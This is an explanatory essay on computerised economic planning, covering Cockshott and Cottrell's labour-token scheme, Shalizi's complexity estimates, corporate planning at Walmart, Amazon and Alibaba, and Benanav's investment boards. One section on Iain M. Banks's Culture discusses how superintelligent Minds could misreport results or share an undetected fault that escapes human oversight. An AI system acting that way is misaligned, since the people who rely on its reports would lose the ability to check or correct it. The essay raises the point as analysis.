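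Paul Cockshott is a computer scientist in Glasgow, and Allin Cottrell is an economist in North Carolina. They wrote the book in the late 1980s, when the Soviet system was in crisis, as a reply to Alec Nove, who had argued that a modern economy was too complex to plan in detail. They accepted that the Soviet Union had been socialist, but thought it failed because it was undemocratic and its planners used poor methods. They thought a later socialism could be more democratic and plan better.

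### The hours in a loaf of bread

The labour content of a product is all the work that goes into it, including the work of making its materials and machines. Cockshott and Cottrell calculate it from an input-output table. In their small example, 2,000 bakery workers use 2,000 barrels of oil a week to make 40,000 loaves, and 1,000 oil workers use 500 barrels to produce 3,000.

The 3,000 barrels contain 1,000 weeks of direct work plus the work in the 500 barrels used up in producing them. So the remaining 2,500 barrels contain 1,000 weeks of work, or 0.4 weeks each. The loaves contain 2,000 weeks of direct work, plus 800 weeks in the 2,000 barrels of oil used to make them (2,000 × 0.4). That makes 2,800 weeks for 40,000 loaves, or 0.07 weeks each.

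With a million products, solving such equations by the method taught in school would take a 1980s supercomputer about 50 billion seconds, or roughly 1,600 years (the book says 16,000, an arithmetic error). But a computer can instead count only direct labour at first, use those rough figures to value the inputs, and repeat.

| Round | Weeks per barrel | Weeks per loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labour only | 0.333 | 0.0500 |
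| 2 | 0.389 | 0.0667 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.0694 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.0699 |

Soviet planners balancing steel and coal by hand used much the same method. It works quickly here because a real table is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. A product needs perhaps a few hundred of the million others as inputs, and the computer can skip the rest. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that about 15 rounds would give four correct digits, in a few minutes on a supercomputer. They also described a cheaper version in which each factory kept its own figures on a personal computer. The television network would broadcast everyone's labour values every 20 minutes, and a factory would phone in any change to its own value.

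Cockshott and Cottrell wanted to count labour hours because low wages make it profitable to waste work. Suppose a digging job takes 200 hours by hand. With an excavator it takes 50 hours, plus fuel and wear equivalent to 125 hours of labour, so the machine saves 25 hours. But if labourers earn £3 an hour, while the product of an hour's work sells for £7.53, as in Britain in 1987, the contractor pays £600 for the job by hand and about £1,090 with the machine. IBM faced this choice in the 1960s and found that workers in Japan could wire computer memories by hand for less than its automated factory in New York State.

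### One radio, two rounds

Workers would receive one labour token for each hour worked, less tax. The tokens would be recorded only on a card. Workers could not give them away or lend them, shops would cancel them once spent, and they might expire at the end of the year. Karl Marx had compared such certificates to theatre tickets. Pay would be nearly equal, and students would earn a wage for studying. Planners would still count an hour of skilled work as more than an hour, because training also takes labour.

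Each product would carry a label showing its labour content, but the shop would charge the highest price at which all the stock would sell. Planners would compare the two. In the book's example, a product that takes 10 hours to make sells for 12 tokens, a ratio of 1.20. If the product were a radio and planners changed orders by the same percentage as the gap between price and labour content, they would raise an initial order of 1,000 to 1,200.

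| Period | Radios ordered | Labour content | Price that sells them all | Ratio | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 1.20 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 1,140 |

In the first period, people are willing to give 12 hours of their work for a product that took 10 hours to make, so the planners order more. In the second period, the planners find that they have ordered slightly too much. The book gives only the direction of each change, and the planners have to find the size by trial and error.

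The first increase takes 2,000 hours of work, which have to come from products with low ratios because the plan fixes the total hours for consumer goods. For the same reason, planners compare the radio's ratio with the average for all consumer goods, which may not be exactly 1. If people run down their savings and prices in general rise to 5 percent above labour content, a ratio of 1.05 means output is about right.

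The labour content can also change with output. If making 1,200 radios instead of 1,000 lowered it to 9 hours, the second ratio would be 9.5 / 9 = 1.06, and the planners would order more radios instead of fewer.

This is a good answer to part of the question that divided Fedorenko's institute. Nobody has to decide in advance how many loaves of bread a pair of shoes is worth, because people show it by what they buy. Volkonskii's proposal to follow users' demand gave more say to people with more rubles, and nearly equal pay removes most of that problem.

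The ratio is also harder to cheat than a Soviet target. Inedible meat counted toward a target in tons, but shoppers would refuse to pay for it. A factory could raise its ratio by reporting fewer hours than its staff worked, but the staff would then receive fewer tokens.

These protections work only for goods and services that consumers pay for. A steel mill supplies factories that get their inputs from the planners without paying for them, so no shop price would reveal bad steel. Schools and hospitals would be free, so prices wouldn't reveal poor service there either.

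Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, asks how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market at all. Cockshott and Cottrell call this exchange "a market of sorts". Their plan instead abolishes the market between firms, and with it the profit a firm can make by paying its workers less.

### Votes, juries and what is left for the computer

Shoppers can't choose between radios and hospitals as they do between radios and shoes, so Cockshott and Cottrell would put the biggest choices to a popular vote, including the level of taxes and the shares of national income that go to investment, health and education. The ballot would state the amounts in hours of work, because voters can judge whether three hours a week is too much for the health service more easily than they can judge a budget in billions.

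Each voter could ask for a service's budget to rise or fall. If the largest change allowed is x percent and y percent of voters want an increase, the budget changes by

(2y − 100) × x / 100 percent

If the limit is 10 percent and 60 percent of voters are in favour, the health budget would rise by 2 percent, or about three and a half minutes of work a week. Taxes would then adjust automatically, so voters could not raise spending without also raising taxes.

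Teams of economists would draw up alternative overall plans, and a jury of citizens would choose one. The jurors would be selected by lot, as many officials were in ancient Athens. Similar councils would supervise industries, broadcasting and the health service, and some would include people who work there. Once the voters and the jury have fixed how many hours of labour go to consumer goods, the feedback rule sets the number of radios, and a program calculates how much steel, power and labour each factory receives.

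Shalizi (2012) argues in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that citizens can vote only on summaries of a plan, and that filling in the details takes as many value judgments as the summary did. Shoppers' purchases settle the details for goods such as radios, but a vote for 2 percent more health spending doesn't determine whether the money goes to midwives or hip operations. A jury could take up that question, though it would depend on the economists for its options. Cockshott and Cottrell admit that it is unclear how democratic the planning of new industries 10 or 15 years ahead can be, since at first only a few researchers understand the technology.

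The choice of discount rate can determine whether a large project goes ahead. A tidal barrage across the Severn estuary would have taken less labour over its lifetime than coal-fired power stations, but more in the first ten years. If an hour of work in 30 years counts as much as an hour today, the barrage is the better choice. The English electricity board, which had to pay interest on what it borrowed, turned it down. Cockshott and Cottrell suggest discounting future hours at the rate of productivity growth, or letting people vote every few years on whether to raise or lower the discount rate. Few voters would understand what they were choosing, but the decision would at least be made publicly.

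### A thousand years for one plan

Nove had quoted an estimate that a complete plan for Ukraine alone would keep the whole world's population busy for ten million years. Shalizi, a statistician, made a more careful estimate for computers. He considered the full problem that Kantorovich had posed, which is to find the best of all possible plans by linear programming. The best guarantee for the algorithms he considered is a number of steps proportional to

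(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the work grows as n^3.5, so a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer with good commercial software could solve a problem with 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumed one second. Nove had counted 12 million products in the Soviet Union, but a plan that includes transport has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion variables, and on Shalizi's assumption solving the problem would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly 1,000 years.

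The result depends heavily on the number of locations. With a million, the same arithmetic gives about 30 trillion years, although few products would need a separate figure in so many places. Shalizi says that computers would have to double in speed 35 times, over about half a century, to cancel out the factor of 30 billion, which would bring the calculation back to one second. An annual plan doesn't need that speed. Ten doublings would be enough to finish in a year, plus seven or eight to make up for his generous starting point.

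Algorithms improve as well. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. That is a speed-up of about 43 million times, of which faster chips would explain a factor of only perhaps a thousand.

The estimate also favours the planners by assuming that they have accurate data and an agreed objective, and that doubling output always takes double the inputs. But a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same with ten passengers as with a hundred, and there is no general method for solving large problems with many such fixed costs. Shalizi adds that the textbook proofs that markets are efficient also fail when there are fixed costs.

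Accepting an approximate plan saves little time, because the computing time in the formula depends on the logarithm of the permitted error. Allowing an error of one percent instead of one in a million cuts the time by only two thirds. Shalizi also suspects that finding any plan above some standard is no easier than finding the best one, since a planner could keep raising the standard until reaching the best.

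A better reply is that production tables are sparse. Shalizi agrees that this makes the equations for labour content quick to solve, and notes that mathematicians have had methods for doing so since the early nineteenth century. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, used equations of this kind and found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. But Shalizi objects that solving such equations only adds up the resources for a plan whose quantities and methods somebody has already chosen.

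He is right that these are different problems, but Cockshott and Cottrell don't need to solve the harder one in a single calculation. In their plan, the quantities are corrected from one period to the next based on what shoppers buy, so the computer never has to find the best list of goods. In a new preface to *Towards a New Socialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2004) also mention a method Cockshott published in 1990 for fitting a plan to existing machines. It uses a technique from neural network research to search for the plan that comes closest to the desired outputs.

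The remaining choice is the method of production, such as whether to dig by hand or with an excavator. In the labour-time scheme, an engineer picks the method that takes fewer hours of labour, which doesn't require a supercomputer. This would be the right choice whatever people wanted to buy if labour were the only scarce resource and doubling output always took double the inputs. The scheme needs little computation largely because labour is the only resource it tries to save.

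Solvers have become more powerful since Shalizi wrote. Newer "first-order" methods mostly multiply by the table repeatedly, so they benefit more from its zeros and run well on graphics processors, though they may need a great many rounds. A record for the largest linear program would still not settle the argument, because the difficulty depends on how the variables are connected as well as on how many there are. Even an enormous problem can be easy to solve if it splits into nearly separate parts.

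Shalizi sees no reason to expect this of an economy in which every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Planners could ignore some of the connections and give each part of the economy its own processor, but each processor would then behave much like a firm, and something would have to coordinate them. He describes the difficulty of planning as one of scale, not principle, and expects planners to handle a wider range of problems as computing power grows.

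### What an hour of work leaves out

Labour content does not measure how much scarce material a product uses up, as Mises objected in 1920, and it also averages out differences between natural sites. Suppose half of a country's oil comes from easy wells, at 0.2 weeks of work a barrel, and half from difficult ones, at 0.6. If the easy wells are already at full capacity, each extra barrel takes 0.6 weeks, and a planner who uses the average of 0.4 will order too much oil. A market accounts for this difference through rent, which the owners of the easy wells collect.

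Cockshott and Cottrell reply that rent protects nature badly. The worst oil well in use yields no rent, although its oil is just as irreplaceable, and companies have felled ancient forests because the land cost them almost nothing. They also reject any method that reduces such decisions to a single number, in hours or in money. If a dam would flood a beautiful valley where rare wildlife lives, they want scientists to investigate, the press to debate it at length, and the public to vote.

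A referendum is a sensible way to decide about a dam. It is much less useful for the small choices engineers make every day between slightly cleaner and slightly dirtier materials, because nobody can hold one for each choice. Cockshott and Cottrell themselves say that a society with an overriding limit on energy might do well to count in energy instead of labour, but a society may face several such limits at once.

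In *Rationality and Distribution in the Socialist Economy*, a thesis that Cockshott helped supervise, Dapprich (2020) replaces labour content with opportunity cost, which is what people must give up to get one more unit of something. Suppose a canteen's bean meals and beef meals each take an hour of work, but a bean meal causes 1 kilogram of emissions and a beef meal causes 3. There is labour to spare, but emissions are limited to 120 kilograms. The canteen makes 30 meals of each kind, which reaches the limit, and both sell for one token.

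Both meals have a price-to-labour ratio of 1, so the planners change nothing. But a beef meal has three times the opportunity cost of a bean meal, because it produces as many emissions as three bean meals. Since people will pay no more for beef than for beans, the planners should make fewer beef meals. Cutting ten would allow 30 more bean meals without raising emissions.

Dapprich compared labour values with opportunity costs in a computer simulation of small economies with two consumer products and an energy supply. With a limit on emissions, production adjusted better under opportunity costs than under labour values. But in one of the three test economies, where each product could be made in two ways, the results were almost identical. Although the simulated economies are small, the reason for the improvement is simple enough that it should also apply to larger ones. *Optimal Planning with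 Consumer Feedback* (Dapprich 2023) develops the approach further.

The repair requires more computation, because finding opportunity costs means solving a full linear program, which labour accounting avoids. When Dapprich timed the calculation on randomly generated economies, the computing time grew roughly as n^3.3, close to Shalizi's n^3.5. A planner could perhaps use opportunity costs for broad groups of products and labour content for the products within each group, but this would miss differences in opportunity cost within a group.

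Opportunity costs also reflect only the limits that someone has entered. If the program caps carbon but has no limit on river pollution, a method's opportunity cost leaves out any harm it does to rivers. Someone still has to choose the carbon cap, too. Samothrakis scores environmental damage separately from what the plan delivers. A plan that supplies all the bread people need but only 60 percent of the medicine scores 60 percent, its worst result, so extra bread can't make up for missing medicine. The damage score adds up every kind of harm, so planners still have to decide how much a ton of carbon counts against a polluted river.

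### Products that are not in the table

An input-output table lists products that already exist and known ways of making them. In *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, Megger (2025) argues from the Austrian side that this is why faster computers don't help. He concedes that Mises put too much weight on the need for a common unit, and that an algorithm can work out which goods a given set of resources could produce. But in his view the real economic problem is adapting to events nobody foresaw, which requires entrepreneurs who notice possibilities and risk their own property on them.

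Cockshott and Cottrell accept that a changing economy needs constant experiments, but see no reason why only capitalists could run them. They propose an "innovation budget", an agreed share of society's working time. Enterprises or groups with an idea could apply for part of it. Two or more separate agencies would award the grants, so that an inventor turned down by one could try another. Successful products would join the regular plan, and successful methods would go into the input-output table.

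Some historical evidence supports this. Shalizi notes that American governments paid for satellite navigation and for much of the early development of microelectronics. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that capitalist countries differ greatly in how well they innovate, so markets can't be the whole explanation.

Megger also appeals to philosophers who doubt that human thought is algorithmic. This is less convincing, because people in a planned economy would still think. His point about risk is stronger. An official who backs a bad idea wastes society's labour time rather than their own savings, so they may be careless, or so afraid of blame that they approve only safe ideas.

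The feedback rule could also end production of new products too early. The first radios might take 40 hours each to build and sell for 30 tokens, a ratio of 0.75, so the planners would cut the order before anyone learned to make them in 10 hours. Such a product would need support from the innovation budget for several years, and someone would have to judge when to stop. Private investors face the same judgment and often get it wrong, but there are many of them, and an inventor needs to convince only one. The scheme would come closer to this if more agencies had their own budgets.

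## Fully automated luxury communism and the example of Walmart and Amazon

Cockshott and Cottrell's planners count hours of work because labour is scarce. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani expects machines to end this and most other kinds of scarcity. The same year, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* that big companies already plan on the scale of whole countries, so socialists can show that planning works without waiting for new machines.

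### When the next copy costs almost nothing

Bastani expects the costs of labour, energy, minerals, health care and food to fall towards zero. He predicts that robots and AI will do the work, solar panels and batteries will supply the energy, asteroid mines will supply the minerals, gene editing will prevent inherited diseases, and factories will grow meat from cells. He extrapolates from information technology, which has kept getting cheaper and more powerful, and calls the result "extreme supply" (interview in Exeposé, 2019).

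Bastani argues that under abundance, production for profit "begins to malfunction". Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a gene therapy, and each dose then costs $1 to make. If rivals can copy it, competition pushes the price towards $1 and the company never recovers its $100 million. With a patent, it can charge $1,000, but then people go without a treatment that costs $1 to make. Bastani calls this artificial scarcity.

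UnHerd's review responds with the history of lighting. In 1800, an hour of light as bright as a 100-watt bulb cost about $150 in today's prices, and capitalism made it cheap without malfunctioning. This is a fair reply for lighting, because each hour of light still costs something and a supplier can charge for it. It is weaker for gene therapies and software, where nearly all of the cost comes before the first copy is made.

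In a linear program, a good in extreme supply has a shadow price of zero, like the idle machine time in the bread-and-shoes town. Nobody has to ration it, so real abundance would make the Soviet argument over what to maximize much less urgent. But when one limit disappears, another usually starts to matter. A country with free energy and no wages would still have to decide who gets the houses by the sea. The critique *Fully automated luxury barbarism* also argues that Bastani calls for more of the economic activity that wrecks the climate.

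Bastani uses "communism" to mean a society of abundance in which nobody has to work and people no longer separate their jobs from their free time. He relies on machines to create the abundance and on politics to distribute it. Ghodsee's *Summer Reading* quotes his view that Marx never expected politics alone to bring about the change to communism. In this view, the working class had to gain power, but it also needed new ideas, technologies and social relations.

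The institutions he proposes are fairly familiar. According to Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the public sector would begin by ending outsourcing and providing its services itself. A review quoted on Penguin Random House's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* page lists worker-owned businesses, people's banks, planet taxes and universal basic services, which are necessities that everyone receives as a right. This list falls well short of central planning, which The American Prospect defines as government ownership and direction of most of the land, plant and equipment, and it doesn't include planning by computer.

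Bastani wants machines to do the work and people to make the decisions, but he says less about how people would get control of the machines. The review *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’* finds that he lacks a theory of power and class struggle. This gap is serious because the owners of the robots would have little reason to share them, and workers whom nobody needs can't exert pressure by striking.

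### Walmart, Sears and the size of Switzerland

Phillips and Rozworski (2019), in *We're Not Defending Walmart, We're Just Intrigued*, call Walmart a "low-down dirty villain of a company" but admire its logistics. Walmart's managers decide where goods go, as managers do in nearly every firm, and its stores, warehouses and trucks don't bid against each other for them. The economist Ronald Coase made the theoretical point in 1937, when he explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of using the market for every small transaction.

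Econlib quotes the pair's claim that Walmart, if it were a country, would have an economy roughly the size of Switzerland's. Comparisons like this usually set a firm's sales against a country's national product, which overstates the firm's relative size. A shop that buys a shirt for $16 and sells it for $20 has sales of $20 but adds only $4 to the economy. Other people planned the growing of the cotton, the making of the cloth and the sewing. Even so, Walmart coordinates an enormous number of deliveries without holding an auction for each truck.

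*Failing to Plan* (Rozworski and Phillips, 2019) describes how Sears, a rival of Walmart, replaced internal planning with internal competition. Its chairman, Edward Lampert, an admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand, split the company into 30 and later 40 competing units, each with its own president, board and profit statement. The appliance unit had to pay the branding unit a fee when it sold Kenmore, Sears's own brand, so it gave rival brands better positions in the shop. The sporting goods unit got a boys' mini-bike onto the cover of the Mother's Day circular. Sears lost about $10.4 billion between 2011 and 2016.

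Sears is weak evidence because it is only one company, and it was also losing customers to Walmart and Amazon and spending very little on its stores. The details are still convincing, because they show units gaining at the firm's expense. Rozworski and Phillips then ask whether society isn't also an organization, with coal and oil companies acting like Sears's units. One difference is that a country has no single figure like Sears's total profit, from which everyone at the company could see that the experiment had failed.

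### How Amazon decides what to stock

In 2025 Amazon introduced a forecasting model that uses weather and holidays as well as sales history to predict demand, such as that for sunscreen on Cape Cod in summer. Amazon reports that the model improved national forecasts for deal events by 10 percent and regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20 percent. The model covers more than 400 million items over 270 time spans, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon revamps supply chain, last mile delivery, warehouses with AI models*.

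A forecast doesn't settle how much to buy. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to do that. For each product and period, its reward is

price × units sold − cost × units ordered

and the network maximizes the sum of these rewards over all products and future periods, with later money counting for less. The objective is therefore discounted cash flow. Suppose a kettle costs Amazon $20 and sells for $30. One more kettle gains $10 if somebody buys it and loses $20 if nobody ever does, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of a sale is above two thirds. In practice an unsold kettle may sell next month, so a lower chance will do.

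Sales figures understate demand when a product runs out, so Madeka and colleagues correct them using the number of people who viewed the product's page. If 5 percent of viewers normally buy a kettle, and 1,000 people view it while it is out of stock, the program adds 50 kettles to its estimate of demand. Soviet planners had no comparable way to count shoppers who found an empty shelf and went home. But the estimate includes only people who can pay the price, and a warehouse worker's back pain affects the program's objective only if it costs Amazon money.

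The products also compete for space. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) explains that Amazon can't feasibly optimize all of them together, so a second network forecasts a shadow price for storage. If a cubic foot costs $2 this week, a pillow that takes up two cubic feet has to earn at least $4 to be worth ordering. This closely resembles what Soviet mathematical economists wanted, with the centre sending out shadow prices and each enterprise responding to them. Prices inside a firm can therefore be useful when a program sets them for the good of the whole firm, even though they can be harmful when each unit sets them for its own good, as at Sears.

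Amazon has even made part of its planning less centralized. Its software used to fill each order from the nearest warehouse in the country that had the product. When one warehouse ran short, the software drew on the next, which then ran short too, and parcels travelled further. *Improved Speed via Regional Fulfillment* (2026) describes how Amazon split the network into regions that fill orders independently, giving up some economies of scale for speed. Many goods in Amazon's warehouses are outside its plan because independent sellers own them and decide how much to stock. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) explains that a platform can influence those decisions only indirectly, for instance by how it divides customers among sellers.

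### Jack Ma's X-ray machine

In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, told a forum of entrepreneurs that the planned economy would keep growing over the next 30 years. He said that with enough data, people might find the market's invisible hand. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes him comparing data to "an X-ray machine and a CT machine for the world economy".

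Alibaba now plans much as Ma imagined, though on a smaller scale. By October 2025 a single neural network was ordering stock for all of the over 100,000 products that the company itself sells on Tmall, held in about 20 warehouses. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba gave up the textbook objective, which needs a cost for each missing unit and each leftover one, because nobody could measure those costs well. The network instead minimizes a weighted mix of the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time a unit waits in the warehouse.

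Either number alone would be a bad target, because a program could shorten the time goods wait by keeping the shelves nearly bare, or avoid running out by buying far too much. Even a shop therefore had to decide how much weight to give each, and Alibaba's managers chose weights that suited the business. In one test, the company treated a one percent cut in stockouts as worth about two days of waiting. After the main rollout in April 2025, goods waited one to two days less than a simulation of the old software predicted, with no clear change in stockouts.

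Mises Wire objects that sales data record past choices and can't predict future ones. That is too sweeping, since Alibaba predicts well enough to run its warehouses by retraining the network about every six weeks. The objection is stronger for new products. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Fudan Financial Review (2018) called Ma half right and half wrong, arguing that planning with big data conflicts with keeping the data informative. If everyone bought what the plan assigned to them, their purchases wouldn't show what they wanted.

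### What a firm gets from the economy around it

Amazon's formula needs a price and a cost, and both come from outside the company. Competitors' prices largely determine what Amazon charges, and its suppliers' costs affect what it pays. Madeka and colleagues assume that Amazon's orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times, which lets them test a new policy by replaying old data. A planner for a whole country can't assume this, because ordering ten million more kettles would take steel away from other products.

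In *Planned Economy and Economic Planning*, Kónya's central argument against the Walmart book is that firms like Walmart and Amazon have "Huge scale, little depth". He argues that they handle a vast number of finished goods but only the last step of production, and rely on market prices for the costs of all the earlier steps. Phillips and Rozworski acknowledge that corporate plans use prices, but reply that firms also have more and more direct information about people's preferences and the use of resources, such as Amazon's page views.

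The reply works for goods sold in shops. In Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme, a planner could enter a kettle's token price and labour content into Amazon's formula, and the same software could order the kettles. But the reply doesn't work for Mises's example of a railway, because shoppers don't buy railways. To decide whether to build one, the planner would need shadow prices for the whole economy, which a warehouse program doesn't provide.

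Firms can also fail. When Sears declined, its customers could still buy screwdrivers from other stores. Walmart survived a long competition in which many worse planners went bankrupt, so its success is evidence for planning combined with a way of getting rid of bad plans. Phillips and Rozworski could answer that a democracy can vote out its planners, but an election every few years is a much less precise test than losing customers every day.

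Bourne, a critic of the book, accepts that planning suits an organization with a clear aim, such as winning a war or making a profit, but thinks a whole economy has no single aim. Phillips and Rozworski answer that profit is a clear aim but often the wrong one. Oil companies profit from fuel that heats the planet, and no company brings fast internet to a village where it would lose money. They are right, but this weakens the example of Walmart, because the company shows that planners with computers can pursue a simple goal on a huge scale, and socialists want them to pursue a complicated one.

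Phillips and Rozworski want planning to be democratic, and they never claimed that a socialist government could take over these companies' planning systems and leave them unchanged. Whether it could turn the software to other ends is a separate dispute. By their own description, Walmart is a dictatorship inside, where managers tell workers what to do. They blame the profit motive for this, while Kónya blames planning itself. Walmart both plans and seeks profit, so its example can't settle which is responsible.

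Some socialists have since become more cautious. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published an article by Phillips and Rozworski on planning in 2019. In 2026 Vivek Chibber told the magazine that the burden of proof is on the Left to show that a plan can replace the market (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hayek in Jacobin*, 2026). He also saw no reason to blame the Soviet system's misaligned incentives on Russian backwardness or poverty. This shifts the argument from computing to honesty, where Amazon's methods help less because its software can count goods but can't detect whether a factory is hiding spare capacity.

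### Who keeps the Minds kind?

The science fiction of Iain M. Banks describes the Culture, a civilization of thirty trillion people where machines run a planned economy of abundance and no one is poor or forced to work. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explained how it works and wrote that he was convinced a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market, provided that citizens take a continual and decisive part in setting its goals. He thought that every real planned economy had failed to meet this condition.

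In the Culture, computers too simple to be conscious run the factories, so nobody exploits a person or a thinking machine. The Minds, which are vastly more intelligent AIs, run the starships and many of the large ring-shaped habitats where most people live. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected has one vote. A Mind or another supervising machine then usually carries out the decision and monitors the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Aboard ship, humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to them.

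This is a serious oversight problem, since voters depend on the machine that carries out their decision to tell them whether it has done so. The arrangement therefore depends on the Minds being benevolent, and Banks gives several reasons why they would be. Other AIs design them to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts, though none of these desires is a concern for humans. He thinks it "quite possible" that AIs would agree to help the civilization that made them, and that programmers might be able to make this more likely.

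Banks also trusts the Minds' taste. They would find a machine that turned the galaxy into copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. The argument is charming but weak, because a machine built to copy itself doesn't need to find the work interesting. Banks replies that other AIs would catch it and alter its software. They also offer the few of their own AIs that turn out badly a redesign, a smaller role or exile.

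That might work against a single bad Mind, but not against a fault that all of them share. AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history, so an early mistake could pass from each generation to the next, and the Minds checking for it would have it too. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it was generally doing the right thing. The proof always involved statistics, which the Minds would presumably compile.

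The humans' best protection is that they can leave. Habitats and ships are nearly self-sufficient, and when the Culture voted to go to war, the minority that disagreed declared itself neutral and split off. But nearly every starship has its own Mind, which would have to agree to go.

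## Benanav's economy with many criteria and Morozov's objection

Socialists want economic planners to pursue many goals, unlike Walmart's planners, who have one. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, has designed an economy that would pursue many goals without combining them into an objective function. Elected boards would decide what to build, and computers would only advise them.

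### Profit, output and Viennese housing

In *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, the Spanish edition of his essay on going beyond capitalism, Benanav (2025) argues that capitalism puts profit above everything else and that a socialist economy that maximized output would repeat the mistake. He accepts that an economy can achieve a great deal by pursuing a single goal. Average real incomes in the richest countries have risen twentyfold since the 1820s, and the Soviet Union was the fastest-growing large economy from the 1930s to the 1950s. While Soviet output grew by 10 percent a year, planners could misallocate 5 percent of it and still deliver more every year, but the waste became harder to bear when growth slowed. Capitalist growth has slowed too, and Benanav thinks this exposes needs that the pursuit of profit neglected, such as a stable climate and care for the old.

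The diagnosis slightly oversimplifies the Soviet Union, whose economists never agreed on one criterion and whose leaders wanted meat, flats and missiles as well as steel. It fits individual factories better, because the director's bonus depended on a few numbers.

Benanav takes his alternative from Otto Neurath, whose case for planning in physical units had provoked Mises. A housing office in 1920s Vienna could build as many homes as possible, quickly and cheaply, or fewer homes with more light, green space and better sanitation. Neurath thought no technical model could settle the choice. He used "pseudorationalism" to mean the belief that every problem has one best solution, which enough data will reveal. Data can reduce uncertainty about facts, but people are also unsure how much they value a garden against a lower rent, and they change their minds.

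Suppose the office has three plans that cost the same.

| Plan | Flats | Hectares of park |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 700 | 5 |
| C | 600 | 4 |

The office can reject C, because B offers more of both. The city still has to choose between A, which has 300 more flats, and B, which has 3 more hectares of park. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because some pairs of options have a ranking and others don't. A planner with an objective function would choose by giving parks a weight relative to flats. B would win if a hectare counted for more than 100 flats, and A would win if it counted for less. Neurath wanted experts to draw up several complete plans and citizens to choose one.

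Philosophers call goods incommensurable when they have no common scale. This can mean either that there is a right exchange rate between, say, flats and parks but nobody knows how to measure it, or that there is no such rate. Benanav thinks Neurath began with the first view and moved towards the second. Benanav's design depends only on the weaker claim that people disagree about the rate and no measurement will end the disagreement.

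### Two currencies and twenty boards

Neurath never worked out how a society would choose its investments. Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, tries to do so, beginning with money. People would receive credits as wages and a basic income, and would use them to pay for what they consume. Firms would pay each other in points, and nobody could exchange one currency for the other.

Credits disappear once spent, like Cockshott and Cottrell's labour tokens. The firm that made the sale receives points according to its share of all consumer spending. Suppose the country sets aside 1 billion points this quarter for consumer goods, and shoppers spend 2 percent of their credits at one bakery chain. The chain gets 20 million points to spend on flour, rent and labour. The points expire, so it can't save them, pay them out to owners or use them to expand. Schools and clinics get points according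 to the number of people they serve.

Workers belong to Technical Associations, which combine the roles of a guild and a trade union. The associations hire out their members to firms for points and pay them in credits. If welders become scarce, firms have to pay more points for them, but the welders' wages rise only if the associations negotiate a raise among themselves.

Citizens decide how to divide the points. In Benanav's example, 25 percent go to public services, 25 percent to consumer goods, 20 percent to associations, 15 percent to administration and 15 percent to investment. The investment share goes to Investment Boards, one for each sector. *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (Benanav 2025) suggests about twenty boards and describes how they would vote. Their elected members represent workers, users of the product and local communities, perhaps with some technical experts.

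A firm that wants to expand or change its methods sends its board a proposal that gives the cost in points and describes the benefits in their own terms, such as cleaner air or less tiring work. The board rejects proposals that cost more and deliver less than others, then votes on the rest. The proposals with the most votes are funded first, until the budget runs out. Members can try to veto a project they consider harmful, or force a run-off between two incompatible projects. They can support the same project for different reasons, so they never have to agree on how much each criterion should count.

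For changes that involve many sectors, such as phasing out fossil fuels, citizens would set up a Coordinating Committee. It would draw up alternative paths, put them to a referendum, and fund projects that advance the chosen one. The boards would still have to approve each project.

The Data Matrix is an open record of every payment, with shoppers' names removed, combined with figures on emissions, working conditions and well-being. It covers as much of the economy as OGAS would have, but anyone can use it to ask questions such as what would happen if a city built denser housing. It might warn a firm that its supplier is short of stock and recommend another. The firm can ignore the advice, and no algorithm sets its output.

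### An AI program for every school

*A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav's reply to a critic, published in The Ideas Letter, gives an example of a board's choice. A school can try existing AI tools within its ordinary budget without asking anyone. A new program written for the district's curriculum, with hardware and technical staff for every school, would require 20 to 30 million points. If the education sector has 100 million points a year to invest, funding the program means giving up other investments.

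The other proposals in this table are invented, and appear in order of votes. All figures are in millions of points.

| Proposal | Cost | Total if the AI program costs 20 | Total if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School repairs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nursery places | 35 | 75 | 75 |
| AI program | 20 or 30 | 95 | Over budget |
| Craft workshops | 25 | Over budget | 100 |

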